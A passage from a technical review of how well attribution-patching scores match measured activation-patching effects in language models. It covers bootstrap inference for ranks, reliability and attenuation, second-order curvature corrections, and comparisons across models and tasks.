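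Exact ties are probably rare among attention heads, but Hall and Miller show that the same failure occurs when the true gap between two effects is about as large as its standard error. For the heads with effects of 0.80 and 0.75, that happens at 128 prompts. A model with tens of thousands of edges will have some gaps this close to their standard errors at any practical number of prompts.

Bootstrap intervals for ranks tend to be too narrow when items are tied. Hall and Miller give an example with five tied items, where each item's rank should have a mean of 3 and a variance of 2. If one item's estimate is one standard error too high and the other four are exactly right, that item's bootstrap ranks have a mean of 1.95 and a variance of 1.4. The bootstrap is biased and understates the variance, although with enough data it does identify which ranks are possible.

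*Confidence Intervals for Recursive Journal Impact Factors* (2022) also describes simple bootstrap intervals for ranks as too narrow near ties, and *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) advises against them because institutions often differ little. According to *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024), they fail to achieve the intended coverage under ties unless there are only two items. Bayesian intervals don't easily avoid the problem, because a continuous prior rules out ties before any data arrive (*Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets for a Broad Class*, 2025).

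Andrews (2000), in *Inconsistency of the Bootstrap when a Parameter is on the Boundary*, showed that the bootstrap can also fail when the true value is at the edge of its possible range. Horowitz (2018), in *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics*, gives an example in which the true mean is known not to be negative, so the analyst replaces any negative sample mean with zero. If the true mean is zero, the estimate should be zero in half of all samples. But resampled means centre on the sample mean, so 16 per cent of resamples give an estimate of zero if the sample mean is one standard error above zero, and 84 per cent do if it is one standard error below.

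Ranking heads by the absolute value of their mean effect creates a similar problem, because a head with no true effect lies at the lower limit of zero. Its estimated magnitude is positive purely by chance, and the noise from resampling makes it about 41 per cent larger on average. An inconsistent bootstrap can also produce intervals that cover the true value too often. *A Simple Counterexample to the Bootstrap* (Andrews, 1997) shows this for two kinds of percentile interval for a non-negative mean when the true mean is zero.

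### Smaller resamples and other repairs

One repair is the m-out-of-n bootstrap, which draws m prompts with replacement from the n available, with m much smaller than n. Suppose two heads are truly tied, but on 500 prompts one leads by one standard error. That head leads in 84 per cent of ordinary resamples, but in only 62 per cent of resamples of 50 prompts, which is closer to the correct 50 per cent. With 50 prompts, the resampling noise is about three times as large as the error in the original means, so it mostly hides the accidental lead.

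But smaller resamples also hide real differences. If the two heads have observed means of 0.80 and 0.75 over 500 prompts, resamples of 50 reverse their order 27 per cent of the time, although a new set of 500 would reverse it only about 2 per cent of the time. Hall and Miller show that the method gives the right distribution of ranks if every gap is either much larger than the noise at the resample size, m, or much smaller than the noise at the full sample size, n. Effects in a real model probably come in all sizes, so some gaps are likely to fall between these limits.

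The choice of m, the resample size, therefore matters. Hall and Miller choose it by matching the estimated probabilities that pairs of items swap ranks. When they ranked 75 Australian schools by exam results, the ordinary bootstrap gave 95 per cent intervals with an average width of more than 14 places. Resampling 35.5 per cent of the exams at each school made the intervals 58 per cent wider on average. They concede that other choices could replace one factor in their formula. For Andrews's example, *Towards a General Large Sample Theory for Regularized Estimators* (2017) reported that, to its authors' knowledge, no method existed for choosing m from the data.

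Subsampling draws m prompts without replacement, so each subsample is itself a random sample of m prompts from the population. Horowitz explains that this works under much weaker conditions than the bootstrap, including many cases where the bootstrap is inconsistent. Where both methods work, subsampling is less accurate, because its error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), while the bootstrap's error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/2).

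Both methods need rescaling when the statistic is an average, such as the mean of per-prompt correlations. An average over 50 prompts has twice the standard error of an average over 200, so the raw percentiles from draws of 50 give an interval suited to a 50-prompt study. An analyst with 200 prompts who draws 50 at a time therefore has to halve the deviations from the original estimate before forming the interval.

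Another approach is to bootstrap the differences between mean effects, which vary continuously, unlike ranks, and derive the ranks from them. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* uses simultaneous intervals, which are wide enough to cover all the differences at once with the stated probability. If 6 of 144 heads are clearly stronger than a given head and 120 are clearly weaker, its rank lies between 7 and 24. The rank interval remains valid for any number of ties.

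Correcting for multiple comparisons widens the intervals. With a simple correction, comparing one head with 143 others requires a gap of about 3.6 standard errors. If every head has a standard deviation of 0.4 and varies independently, that gap is 0.29 with 50 prompts and 0.09 with 500. Neither number of prompts is large enough to separate 0.80 from 0.75, so the analyst would have to report that fifth and sixth place are undecided.

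Hall and Miller also suggest resampling each item separately when there are many items that depend only weakly on one another. This is risky for attention heads, because they all process the same prompts. For the pair of heads whose effects have a correlation of 0.5, separate resampling would discard the correlation and raise the swap rate from 19 to 27 per cent.

### Resampling adds noise to noisy averages

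A resample of 50 prompts contains about 32 different prompts, or 64 per cent of the original set, and the rest are repeats. For larger sets, the share approaches 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent. Horowitz uses the same figure to show why the bootstrap fails for a maximum. In about 63 per cent of resamples, the largest value is the same as in the original data. An interval for an attribution method's worst error on any prompt would therefore be unreliable.

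Repeated prompts in a bootstrap resample add noise to averages. The mean over 50 prompts varies around the population mean, and the resampled mean varies around that 50-prompt mean with about the same variance. These variances add, so the resampled mean is typically about as far from the population mean as an average over 25 new prompts would be.

Resampling prompts adds noise to means that are already noisy, which can shift the whole bootstrap distribution away from the original estimate. Suppose the true mean scores and true mean effects have a correlation of 0.90 across heads, and sampling noise adds a quarter to the variance of each. If the noise in the scores is unrelated to the noise in the effects, the observed correlation is 0.90/1.25 = 0.72. Resampling adds the same amount of noise again, so the resampled correlations centre on 0.90/1.5 = 0.60. A percentile interval would therefore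 centre further from the true correlation than the original estimate does.

A basic interval moves in the other direction and centres on about 0.84. Horowitz describes a bias correction that does the same by subtracting the average shift, here −0.12, from the estimate. The theory behind it applies to smooth functions of averages. Ranks and top-k sets are not smooth, so the correction is only a rough guide for them.

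The bootstrap correlations can also shift upwards if scores and effects come from the same prompts. Suppose the true correlation is 0.60, but the noise in the scores has a correlation of 0.90 with the noise in the effects because an unusual prompt changes a head's score and its effect together. With the same amount of noise as before, the observed correlation is 0.66 and the bootstrap correlations centre on 0.70. Comparing their average with the original estimate reveals a shift in either direction and takes one line of code.

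This extra noise does not explain why Méloux and colleagues found lower circuit overlap among bootstrap datasets than among new ones. They compared circuits in pairs, and two resamples of one dataset share that dataset's errors, so the bootstrap circuits should be slightly more alike, if anything. For example, with noise equal to a quarter of the true variance, the correlation between mean scores is 1/1.25 = 0.80 for two new datasets and 1.25/1.5 = 0.83 for two resamples.

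The extra noise would lower the overlap if we compared a resampled circuit with the circuit for the whole population. The mean scores from a resample have a correlation of 0.82 with the true means, compared with 0.89 for a new dataset. A difference in dataset size could matter more. If the new datasets had four times as many prompts, the correlation between two of them would be 0.94, compared with 0.83 for resamples.

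### Small prompt sets

With few prompts, percentile intervals are too narrow even for a simple average. The bootstrap treats the sample as if it were the population, which understates the variance by a factor of (n − 1)/n, and it makes no allowance for the error in estimating that variance. If the values are normally distributed and the bootstrap distribution is roughly normal too, a nominal 95 per cent interval has approximately the following coverage:

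| Independent prompts | Actual coverage |
|---|---|
| 5 | 85% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 93% |
| 50 | 94% |

Skewed values usually make this worse. For an average of per-prompt correlations, an ordinary t interval corrects most of the problem because it uses a larger multiplier for small samples. A bootstrap that draws 14 whole IOI templates gives results like those in the rows for 10 and 20, however many names the analyst puts into each template.

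Small prompt sets can also produce a bootstrap interval with no width. If an attribution method identifies the strongest head on 5 out of 5 prompts, every resample has a success rate of 100 per cent, so both ends of the interval are 100 per cent. But a method that succeeds on only 55 per cent of prompts would get 5 out of 5 about once in 20 attempts. One that succeeds on 86 per cent would get 20 out of 20 about as often. An exact binomial interval is a better choice in these cases.

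### Reliability and the highest correlation one can observe

A low correlation between scores and effects may come from bad scores or from noisy measurements of the effects. Reliability helps separate the two. It is the share of the variance in measured values that would recur if someone repeated the measurements on new prompts or with new random draws. If the true mean effects of the heads have a variance of 0.64 and the noise adds 0.36, the reliability is 0.64.

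Noise that is unrelated to the true values does not change the covariance between scores and effects, but it increases their standard deviations and so lowers the correlation:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of scores × reliability of reference).

Under the attenuation formula, if the scores are perfectly reliable and the reference has a reliability of 0.64, the observed correlation cannot exceed √0.64 = 0.80 on average, even for a perfect method. An observed correlation of 0.60 would then correspond to a true correlation of 0.75. The formula is exact for Pearson's correlation in large samples but only approximate for Spearman's.

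Averaging over more prompts raises the ceiling. If averages over 50 prompts have a reliability of 0.64, averages over 200 independent prompts have a reliability of 4 × 0.64 / (1 + 3 × 0.64) = 0.88, which raises the ceiling from 0.80 to 0.94.

The formula fails when scores and reference effects come from the same prompts. Suppose a method reproduces the measured effect exactly on every prompt. Its mean scores then equal the mean effects, so the correlation is 1, however few prompts there are. But if the scores and effects each have a reliability of 0.64, the formula predicts an observed correlation of 0.64, and correcting the observed value would give 1/0.64 = 1.56. A corrected correlation above 1 is a sign that the scores and effects share sampling error, although shared error can also inflate the corrected correlation without pushing it above 1.

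The formula is also misleading for claims about only the tested prompts. Repeating activation patching on the same 50 prompts gives the same effects apart from rounding, so the reliability of the reference is close to 1 and measurement noise can't explain a low correlation. The same 50 measured effects can be much less reliable as estimates for all IOI prompts.

### Splitting the prompts in half

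An analyst can separate these cases by dividing the prompts at random into halves A and B, then averaging the scores and effects within each half. The table gives invented correlations across heads for three situations:

| Correlation across heads | Exact scores, few prompts | Poor scores, many prompts | Fair scores, few prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects in A with effects in B | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
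| Scores in A with scores in B | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Scores in A with effects in A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Scores in A with effects in B | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Last row corrected for attenuation | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The correlation between scores in A and effects in B is the right one to correct, because the two halves contain different prompts and so have independent sampling errors. This correlation is 0.48 in both right-hand columns, but for different reasons. With poor scores and many prompts, the effects are almost the same in both halves, so the low correlation must come from the scores. With fair scores and few prompts, much of the disagreement comes from noise in the averages, and correcting for it raises the correlation to 0.75.

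In that last case, the uncorrected correlation within A is 0.82, higher than the corrected 0.75. The uncorrected figure measures how well the scores match the effects on the prompts in A, including the peculiarities of those prompts. The corrected figure estimates how well the average scores would match the average effects if the analyst had unlimited prompts.

The result from a single split depends on chance, so the analyst should average the results over many random splits. Prompts from the same template belong in the same half, because otherwise the sampling errors of the two halves are not independent. Each half has only half the prompts, so its reliability is lower than that of the full set. A reliability of 0.64 for a half corresponds to 2 × 0.64/1.64 = 0.78 for the full set.

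Top-k precision has no equally simple correction, but the same split gives a useful comparison. If the five strongest heads by measured effect in A include only 70 per cent of the five strongest in B, a method whose top five from A also include 70 per cent of those in B is doing about as well as the measured effects from A. A method could do better than this if its scores vary less from prompt to prompt than the effects do.

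When the intervention is random, the analyst can also repeat it on the same inputs. Han and Kim (2026) did this in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, for models that use ultrasound video to estimate how much of its blood the heart pumps out with each beat. They replaced the left ventricle in each video with pixels drawn at random from other parts of the image, and measured how much more this changed the estimate than replacing a random control region of equal area did. Because both the pixels and the control region were random, the same video could give a different result each time.

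They ran two independent batches of three draws for each video, A and B, and computed the reliability of the combined measurement as

λ = Cov(A, B) / Var((A + B)/2).

The noise in the two batches is unrelated, so their covariance reflects only real differences between videos. The reliability was 0.899, 0.957 and 0.981 in three conditions. By the attenuation formula, noise from the random replacement would lower a correlation with perfectly reliable scores by about 5 per cent in the worst condition and 1 per cent in the best. These reliabilities are for differences between videos. An attribution study would usually need the reliability across components, which is calculated in the same way.

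High reliability does not show that the intervention suits the question. For one of the models, replacing the ventricle in all 32 frames moved the estimate twice as much as replacing the control region. When Han and Kim replaced it only in the two frames that experts had annotated, the ratio of the ventricle's effect to the control's was 0.95, so the ventricle seemed not to matter. The model could apparently get the same information from the other 30 frames. Each measurement could give consistent results when repeated, but the two would still disagree.

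### Intervals around a biased estimate

A bootstrap interval for an attribution score shows how much the score depends on the sample, but not how far it is from the true effect. In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate, from a table of observations, how much an outcome would change if someone raised the value of a given column. They tested it on simulated tables, so they knew the true effects. They resampled the rows of each table 100 times and checked how often the nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true effect.

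The table shows coverage for five kinds of simulated data. The last column gives a rough estimate of how much wider the intervals would have to be to reach nominal coverage, assuming normal errors whose spread is proportional to the interval's width.

| Simulated data | Actual coverage | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, causal direction recoverable | 82% | 1.5 times |
| Linear, causal direction not recoverable | 39% | 3.9 times |
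| Hidden common causes | 72% | 1.8 times |
| Random neural networks | 56% | 2.5 times |
| Mixture of types | 65% | 2.1 times |

Coverage was lowest where different causal structures could have produced the same observations. There, the network's estimate tends towards an average over the possible structures, and resampling rows can't show which one is correct. Among columns that affected the outcome, the intervals contained the true effect only 25 per cent of the time.

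The interval widths were still useful for ranking the estimates by likely error, but they were a poor measure of how large the error was. The Spearman correlation between a column's bootstrap standard deviation and the absolute error of its estimate ranged from 0.65 to 0.90. When Flaxman and colleagues dropped the columns with the largest standard deviations, the average error among the rest fell steadily, while dropping columns at random made no difference. No single correction would fix the widths, because the widening needed differs so much between kinds of data.

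These intervals come from resampling rows of a table, so the coverage figures don't apply to language models, though the underlying problem does. Resampling the IOI prompts would show how much the attribution-patching score of GPT-2's head L4H11 varies. But the gradient misses most of this head's effect, so more prompts would mainly narrow the interval around a value that is far too low. An interval for the agreement between scores and measured effects avoids this particular problem because the statistic already includes the size of the error.

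## How closely do attribution scores match measured effects, and why do they miss?

Attribution patching underestimates the effect of head L4H11 because it calculates scores as if the output metric kept changing at the rate given by the gradient at the starting activation. In a real model, that rate changes between the two activations, sometimes by a lot.

### Saturated attention

An attention head compares a query vector with a key vector for each token it can read from. The softmax function turns the resulting numbers, one per token, into weights that add up to 1. If one number is much larger than the rest, the attention is saturated, meaning that the largest weight is close to 1 and barely responds to small changes. Kramár and colleagues found that saturation caused many false negatives among queries and keys.

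When only one key changes, softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If x is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, the attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.878. But the slope at x = 6 is only 0.0025, so the gradient estimate is −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02, which is too small by a factor of 44.

The estimate is too large if the run that receives the patch starts on the steep part of the curve. At x = 0 the slope is 0.25, so the same change of −8 gives an estimate of −2.0, but the weight can fall by at most 0.5. Reversing the patching direction can turn an underestimate into an overestimate.

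Kramár and colleagues' correction recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses a gradient only for the rest of the model. It multiplies the difference between the patched and clean attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. In a test on Pythia-12B, the correction accounted for most of the reduction in false negatives.

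### Effects that cancel

A component can affect the output directly and also through later layers. Suppose a head's direct effect is +1.00 and its indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of +0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 per cent, at −0.99, the estimated total is +0.01, a tenth of the true value. If it overstates the indirect effect by 20 per cent, the estimated total is −0.08, which has the wrong sign.

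To reduce such errors, Kramár and colleagues use a method they call GradDrop. They compute the scores once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, then add up the absolute values and divide by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one later layer. Dropping that layer gives a score of 1.00, dropping the head's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.01. The result is (1.00 + 10 × 0.01)/11 = 0.10. This matches the true effect only by coincidence, since a 24-layer model would give 0.05. Either value puts the head much higher on the list than 0.01 would. The extra compute is one backward pass per layer.

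As evidence for cancellation, Kramár and colleagues reported the ratio of direct effect to total effect, which is 10 in the example. Among neurons, the three worst false negatives that GradDrop corrected had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 for components with any direct effect. Cancellation between direct and indirect effects cannot explain the ratio of 0, because that component has no direct effect. Two indirect paths may have cancelled each other instead.

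Zhang and Wang reimplemented both corrections and tested them on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M. The median error for attention heads fell from 4.4 per cent (95 per cent interval 3.6 to 5.2) to 2.9 per cent (2.2 to 3.6).

### Curvature in the rest of the network

Saturation and cancellation are specific ways a straight-line estimate can fail. Zhang and Wang derive a general expression for the error. Let φ(t) = M(a + tδ) be the output metric when a fraction t of the patch is applied, so that t = 0 is the unpatched run and t = 1 is the full patch. The measured effect is Δ = φ(1) − φ(0). The attribution score is the slope at t = 0, g = φ′(0) = ∇M · δ.

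The curvature at the start is φ″(0) = δᵀHδ. Here H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the entries of the activation, and δᵀHδ picks out the curvature in the direction of the patch. A second-order Taylor expansion gives

φ(1) = φ(0) + φ′(0) + ½φ″(0) + Φ,

where Φ is whatever the first three terms leave out. Subtracting φ(0) and the score from both sides leaves the error:

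Δ − g = ½δᵀHδ + Φ.

The remainder Φ depends on how much the curvature changes along the path:

Φ = ∫₀¹ (1 − t)[φ″(t) − φ″(0)] dt.

If the Hessian changes by at most L₃ per unit of distance, the bracket is at most L₃t‖δ‖³ in size. The integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1 is 1/6, so |Φ| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³/6. Doubling the patch multiplies the quadratic term by four if the starting point stays the same, but multiplies the bound on the remainder by eight.

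In the example with a score of −1.8 and an effect of −2.0, the error is −0.2. If δᵀHδ is −0.3, the quadratic term ½δᵀHδ accounts for −0.15 of that error. Adding this term to the score gives −1.95, which leaves an error of −0.05.

The analyst can compute Hδ without the full Hessian by taking the dot product of the gradient with δ and differentiating the result. On Pythia-410M this took 2.8 times as long as attribution patching. For large patches, Zhang and Wang split the path into K equal steps and apply the correction at each one. This reduces the bound on the remainder by a factor of K², so with five steps the bound is 1/25 as large.

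The sigmoid example needs more than one step. Adding the quadratic term at x = 6, which is −0.079, changes the estimate from −0.020 to −0.098, only about a ninth of the true −0.878. Five steps give −0.92, within 5 per cent of the true value.

A first-order score can also miss an effect completely. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, warn against using the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the clean output as the metric. This divergence is zero on the clean run and can't be negative, so the clean run is a minimum, where every gradient is zero. All attribution scores are therefore zero, however much the patches change the output.

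### A warning computed from the curvature

Zhang and Wang use the quadratic term to flag scores that may be wrong. Their reliability score is

R̃ = |δᵀHδ| / (2|g|),

the size of the quadratic correction relative to the attribution score. Despite the name, a high value means an unreliable estimate. It is unrelated to the statistical reliability of repeated measurements. In the example above, R̃ is 0.15/1.8 = 0.08, which indicates a small error. Near 1, the missing curvature may be as large as the score itself.

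They tested R̃ on 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. Its Spearman correlation with the true relative error was 0.48. For detecting errors above 50 per cent, R̃ had an area under the curve of 0.70 (interval 0.67 to 0.73), which is the probability that a component with such an error has a higher R̃ than one without. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40 per cent of the components and caught 89 per cent of the large errors, but only 36 per cent of the flagged components had a large error.

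These figures imply that about 16 per cent of all components had a large error, so a flagged component is roughly twice as likely as the average component to have one. They also imply that R̃ is a poor guide to large errors beyond the flag. If R̃ ranked components at random within the flagged and unflagged groups, the area would be 0.79, but the reported area is only 0.70. Unless the figures come from different samples, R̃ ranks components worse than chance within at least one group.

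For L4H11, the reliability score R̃ is 1.32, well above the threshold, so it correctly flags the head. But it understates the error in the estimate, because the quadratic term accounts for only 0.230 of the total 0.591.

Zhang and Wang conclude that the main error comes from the downstream network and not from the nonlinearity at the patched component. For neurons, their evidence is less clear than they suggest. If a neuron has input z and output y = f(z), the curvature of the metric is

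d²M/dz² = (d²M/dy²) · f′(z)² + (dM/dy) · f″(z).

The first term comes from the downstream network and the second from the neuron's own activation function. Zhang and Wang compared the full curvature with f″(z) alone and found that it was 2 to 66 times as large and that the two had a correlation of 0.04. A correction of ½f″(z)δ² produced errors above 750 per cent. But this formula leaves out dM/dy, the rate at which the metric responds to the neuron's output, so the comparison doesn't isolate the second term.

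Their other results suggest that the local term matters a good deal. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2 per cent (31.1 to 39.3) when they patched neurons before the activation function and 4.3 per cent (3.7 to 4.9) when they patched them after it. In Pythia-2.8B, the median errors were 35.4 and 6.2 per cent. The activation function is the only part of the model between the two patching points, so it probably causes most of the error for neurons, though attention heads may be different.

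### Which measures detect which errors

The ten heads A to J can show how each kind of error affects the usual measures. Suppose all ten reference effects are positive and a method's scores are exact except for one fault:

| Fault | Spearman, signed | Spearman, magnitudes | Pearson, signed | Slope | Mean absolute error | Top-3 precision, magnitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores halved | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.22 | 1 |
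| 0.5 added to every score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Head A scored 0 instead of 2.00 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Head A scored −2.00 instead of 2.00 | 0.45 | 1 | −0.41 | −0.34 | 0.40 | 1 |

A common scale factor changes the slope and the mean absolute error, but neither correlation. A shared offset changes only the mean absolute error here. If some effects were negative, an offset could also change a ranking by magnitude, since adding 0.5 to an effect of −0.6 reduces its magnitude to 0.1.

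The false negative affects every measure, but the mean absolute error is slightly smaller than when all scores are halved. Spearman's correlation would fall less if there were more than ten heads. Taking absolute values completely hides the wrong sign.

### Edges in a small transformer

Syed and colleagues published an early comparison of attribution scores and measured effects for edges, using a small transformer that completes argument names in Python docstrings. The squared correlation was only 0.27 (a Pearson correlation of 0.52). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, so they concluded that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as important as they are.

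The slope alone does not support this conclusion. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of the effects divided by that of the scores. Dividing the slope by the correlation gives a ratio of 0.531/0.52 = 1.02, so the scores and the effects had almost the same spread. If every score had been exactly twice the effect, the slope would have been 0.5 but the squared correlation would have been 1. One would expect a slope of about a half from scores that are the right size overall but have a lot of error in both directions.

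The largest scores were too high, though. Syed and colleagues took the edge with the highest score and gradually moved its activation from the clean to the corrupted value. The metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so a straight line from the starting point overestimated the total change. The other outliers behaved the same way.

### Errors in fourteen combinations of model and task

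Zhang and Wang give the broadest set of comparisons for attention heads. They take the five heads with the largest measured effects, average the absolute errors of their scores, and divide by the range of the measured effects. For IOI they swapped names. For Greater-Than and factual completion they replaced the token at position 3 with a random one. The metric was the log probability of the right next token. The table shows these errors in per cent, with Kendall's tau over all heads for attribution patching where they report it:

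| Task | Model | Prompts | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated Gradients, ten steps | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 | 100 | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 0.57 |
| IOI | Pythia-410M | 280 | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 0.35 |
| IOI | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50 | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 | – |
| IOI | Gemma-2-2B | 50 | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 0.65 |
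| IOI | Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – | 0.41 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 | 200 | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 0.69 |
| Greater-Than | Pythia-410M | 200 | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 24.6 | 0.58 |
| Greater-Than | Gemma-2-2B | 50 | 7.4 | 0.6 | – | – | – |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.1-8B | 200 | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | – | – |
| Factual | Pythia-410M | 55 | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 | – |
| Factual | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35 | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 | – |
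| Factual | Gemma-2-2B | 55 | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 0.72 |
| Factual | Llama-3.1-8B | 55 | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – | – |
| Factual | Gemma-2-9B | 55 | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – | – |

The error of attribution patching depends mainly on the task. It is 15 to 22 per cent for IOI in all five models, and 42 to 69 per cent for factual completion. The errors in the table have no intervals.

The one-step correction lowers the error in 13 of the 14 cases. The exception is IOI in Pythia-410M, where it more than doubles the error, from 22.3 to 47.5 per cent. Zhang and Wang explain that the patches there are so large that a quadratic curve fitted at the starting point overshoots. The five-step result of 18.0 per cent supports this explanation.

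Curvature does not seem to explain the large errors on factual completion. Integrated Gradients, applied to one head at a time, averages the slope φ′(t) along the path. The exact average equals the measured effect, φ(1) − φ(0), so the error should approach zero with enough steps. Yet with ten steps the error is still 32 to 64 per cent on the three factual tasks where Zhang and Wang ran the method, and the five-step correction has almost exactly the same error. If both methods were still far from the true average, their errors would probably differ. In Pythia-410M on IOI, the error of Integrated Gradients rose slightly, from 17.3 per cent with ten steps to 18.5 per cent with 35.

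If two different approximations agree with each other but not with the reference, both may be accurately estimating a slightly different quantity. For example, the scores and the measured effects might cover different token positions. Very abrupt changes along the path could also cause the mismatch, but 35 steps should then have helped. Comparing the average slope with the patching result on a single prompt would settle which explanation is right.

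The correction may have a similar problem. Zhang and Wang describe computing the second-order term for all components at once and then taking each component's part. If this description is literal, each head's correction would include its interactions with all the other heads, which patching a single head doesn't measure.

Kendall's tau ranges from 0.35 to 0.72, again without intervals. If there are no ties, the scores put 68 to 86 per cent of head pairs in the right order. The highest tau is for factual completion in Gemma-2-2B, where the error on the five strongest heads is 52 per cent. Over the seven cases with both figures, tau and this error have a Spearman correlation of +0.5, so better rankings tended to go with larger errors on the strongest heads. Seven cases are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a high tau does not rule out large errors on these heads, and that they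 need a separate check.

The one-step correction in Pythia-410M is an even clearer example, because it more than doubled the error on IOI while tau went from 0.350 to 0.352.

Some other ranking figures in the study need checking. On factual completion in Gemma-2-2B, GIM and attribution patching have the same tau and the same NDCG at three cut-offs, to three decimal places, yet GIM's top-5 overlap with the measured effects is 18 points lower. The overlap was averaged over prompts differently from tau and NDCG, but identical values on all four of those ranking measures are still unlikely.

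The error depends as much on the kind of component as on the task. Across general sets of prompts, the median error for attention heads was 4 to 7 per cent in four models. For the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, it was 42 per cent (37 to 47) in GPT-2. Patching the residual stream changes much more of the model's state at once, so the resulting change is less likely to be linear.

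Attribution scores matched measured effects almost exactly for the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation into thousands of parts, of which only a few are active at a time. Zhang and Wang scored about 2,500 such features in each of two layers of GPT-2 Small, using 50 IOI prompts. The Pearson correlation with the measured effects was 0.9999 in layer 5 and 0.9996 in layer 9. Each feature is a small part of the activation, so patching it makes only a small change, and the linear estimate behind the score is more accurate for small changes. A few features with large effects may dominate the Pearson correlation, but the mean absolute errors were also small, at 0.00005 in layer 5 and 0.0007 in layer 9.

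Relevance patching (RelP) is meant to reduce the error by changing how gradients pass backwards through parts of the model. Zhang and Wang left it out of their table because it scores components at a different level of detail.

### Why two robot models gave such different results

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* reports Spearman correlations between attribution scores and measured effects of 0.972 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.097 for π0.5. The Pearson correlations were similar, at 0.946 and 0.089. The researchers altered the written instructions in 10,000 time steps from recorded robot demonstrations, for example by using synonyms, reversing directions or deleting the text. They patched the output of the attention block in each layer of the part that generates actions, and used the model's error in predicting the recorded action as the metric.

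In π0.5, reversing a direction such as "left" produced scores with the wrong sign. In four layers the scores were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the measured effects were negative, reaching −0.35. Excluding the reversed directions raised the Spearman correlation to 0.251 (p = 0.07) but the Pearson correlation only from 0.089 to 0.097, so wrong signs explain only part of the failure. The scores were also too small in most layers, especially the early ones, where a patch passes through more of the network before it reaches the output.

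The p-values imply that the correlations cover about 98 data points for GR00T and 63 for π0.5, or 54 without the reversed directions. The counts of 98 and 63 fit seven kinds of altered instruction in 14 layers of GR00T and nine of π0.5. If so, each correlation pools the differences between layers with the differences between alterations. A method could score well partly because it gives higher scores to deleted instructions than to synonyms, which have a smaller effect, even if it orders the layers poorly. A correlation for each alteration would separate the two kinds of difference.

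The study reports p-values but no intervals over prompts. The 10,000 steps come from only ten tasks, so a bootstrap would have to resample whole tasks. The gap between 0.972 and 0.097 is probably too large to be due to sampling, but it comes from only two models, which differ in architecture, training and the number of layers tested.

### When scores and effects measure different things

In all these studies, the score is meant to approximate the measured effect, so a low correlation suggests a bad approximation or an error in the calculation. Other studies compare an attribution with an intervention that measures something else, so their correlations can be low even if every number is exact.

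Nadaf's comparison of reward models is the clearest case of a mismatch. A reward model computes its final score as a weighted sum over its last internal state, which is the sum of the outputs of all earlier parts. Apart from a complication due to normalisation, the reward therefore splits exactly into one direct contribution from each part. Patching a part changes its direct contribution and also everything that later parts compute from it. An early layer can contribute almost nothing directly and still be essential, because the rest of the model depends on its output.

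Nadaf compared the sizes of direct contributions and patching effects for 64 attention and MLP blocks (an MLP block is a layer's set of neurons). In the Skywork model, the Spearman correlations were −0.445 for helpfulness, −0.255 for correctness and −0.067 for safety. In ArmoRM, they were −0.282, +0.125 and +0.075, respectively. For helpfulness in Skywork, the last MLP block had the largest direct contribution (5.60), while the first had the largest patching effect (30.31).

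Each correlation comes from a single pair of answers, because patching all 64 blocks took about 30 minutes per pair. None of the six correlations is strongly positive, which suggests that direct contribution is a poor guide to patching effects in these models, but the individual values could change a lot with another pair.

Nadaf attributes the small patching effects of late MLP blocks to redundancy, since other parts can compensate when one is changed. This can't explain a small effect in the last MLP block, because only normalisation and the final weighted sum come after it. Its direct contribution to the difference between two answers should nearly equal its patching effect. A large contribution with an effect near zero suggests that the two calculations used different quantities or different token positions.

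Part of the disagreement could also come from the patches themselves. The two answers in a pair differ in most of their words, so swapping one block's activations combines parts of two unrelated texts. The effect of 30.31 is nearly five times the average reward difference between helpful and less helpful answers (6.4), so such a patch apparently pushes the model into a state that neither answer would produce.

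Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small transformers with 16 attention heads and four MLP blocks to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Ye scored each component by the average size of the loss gradient with respect to its weights, then compared these scores with the accuracy lost when the component's output was replaced with its average. The Spearman correlation was 0.72 for reversal (standard deviation 0.08 across nine training runs) and 0.27 for sorting (standard deviation 0.24 across ten).

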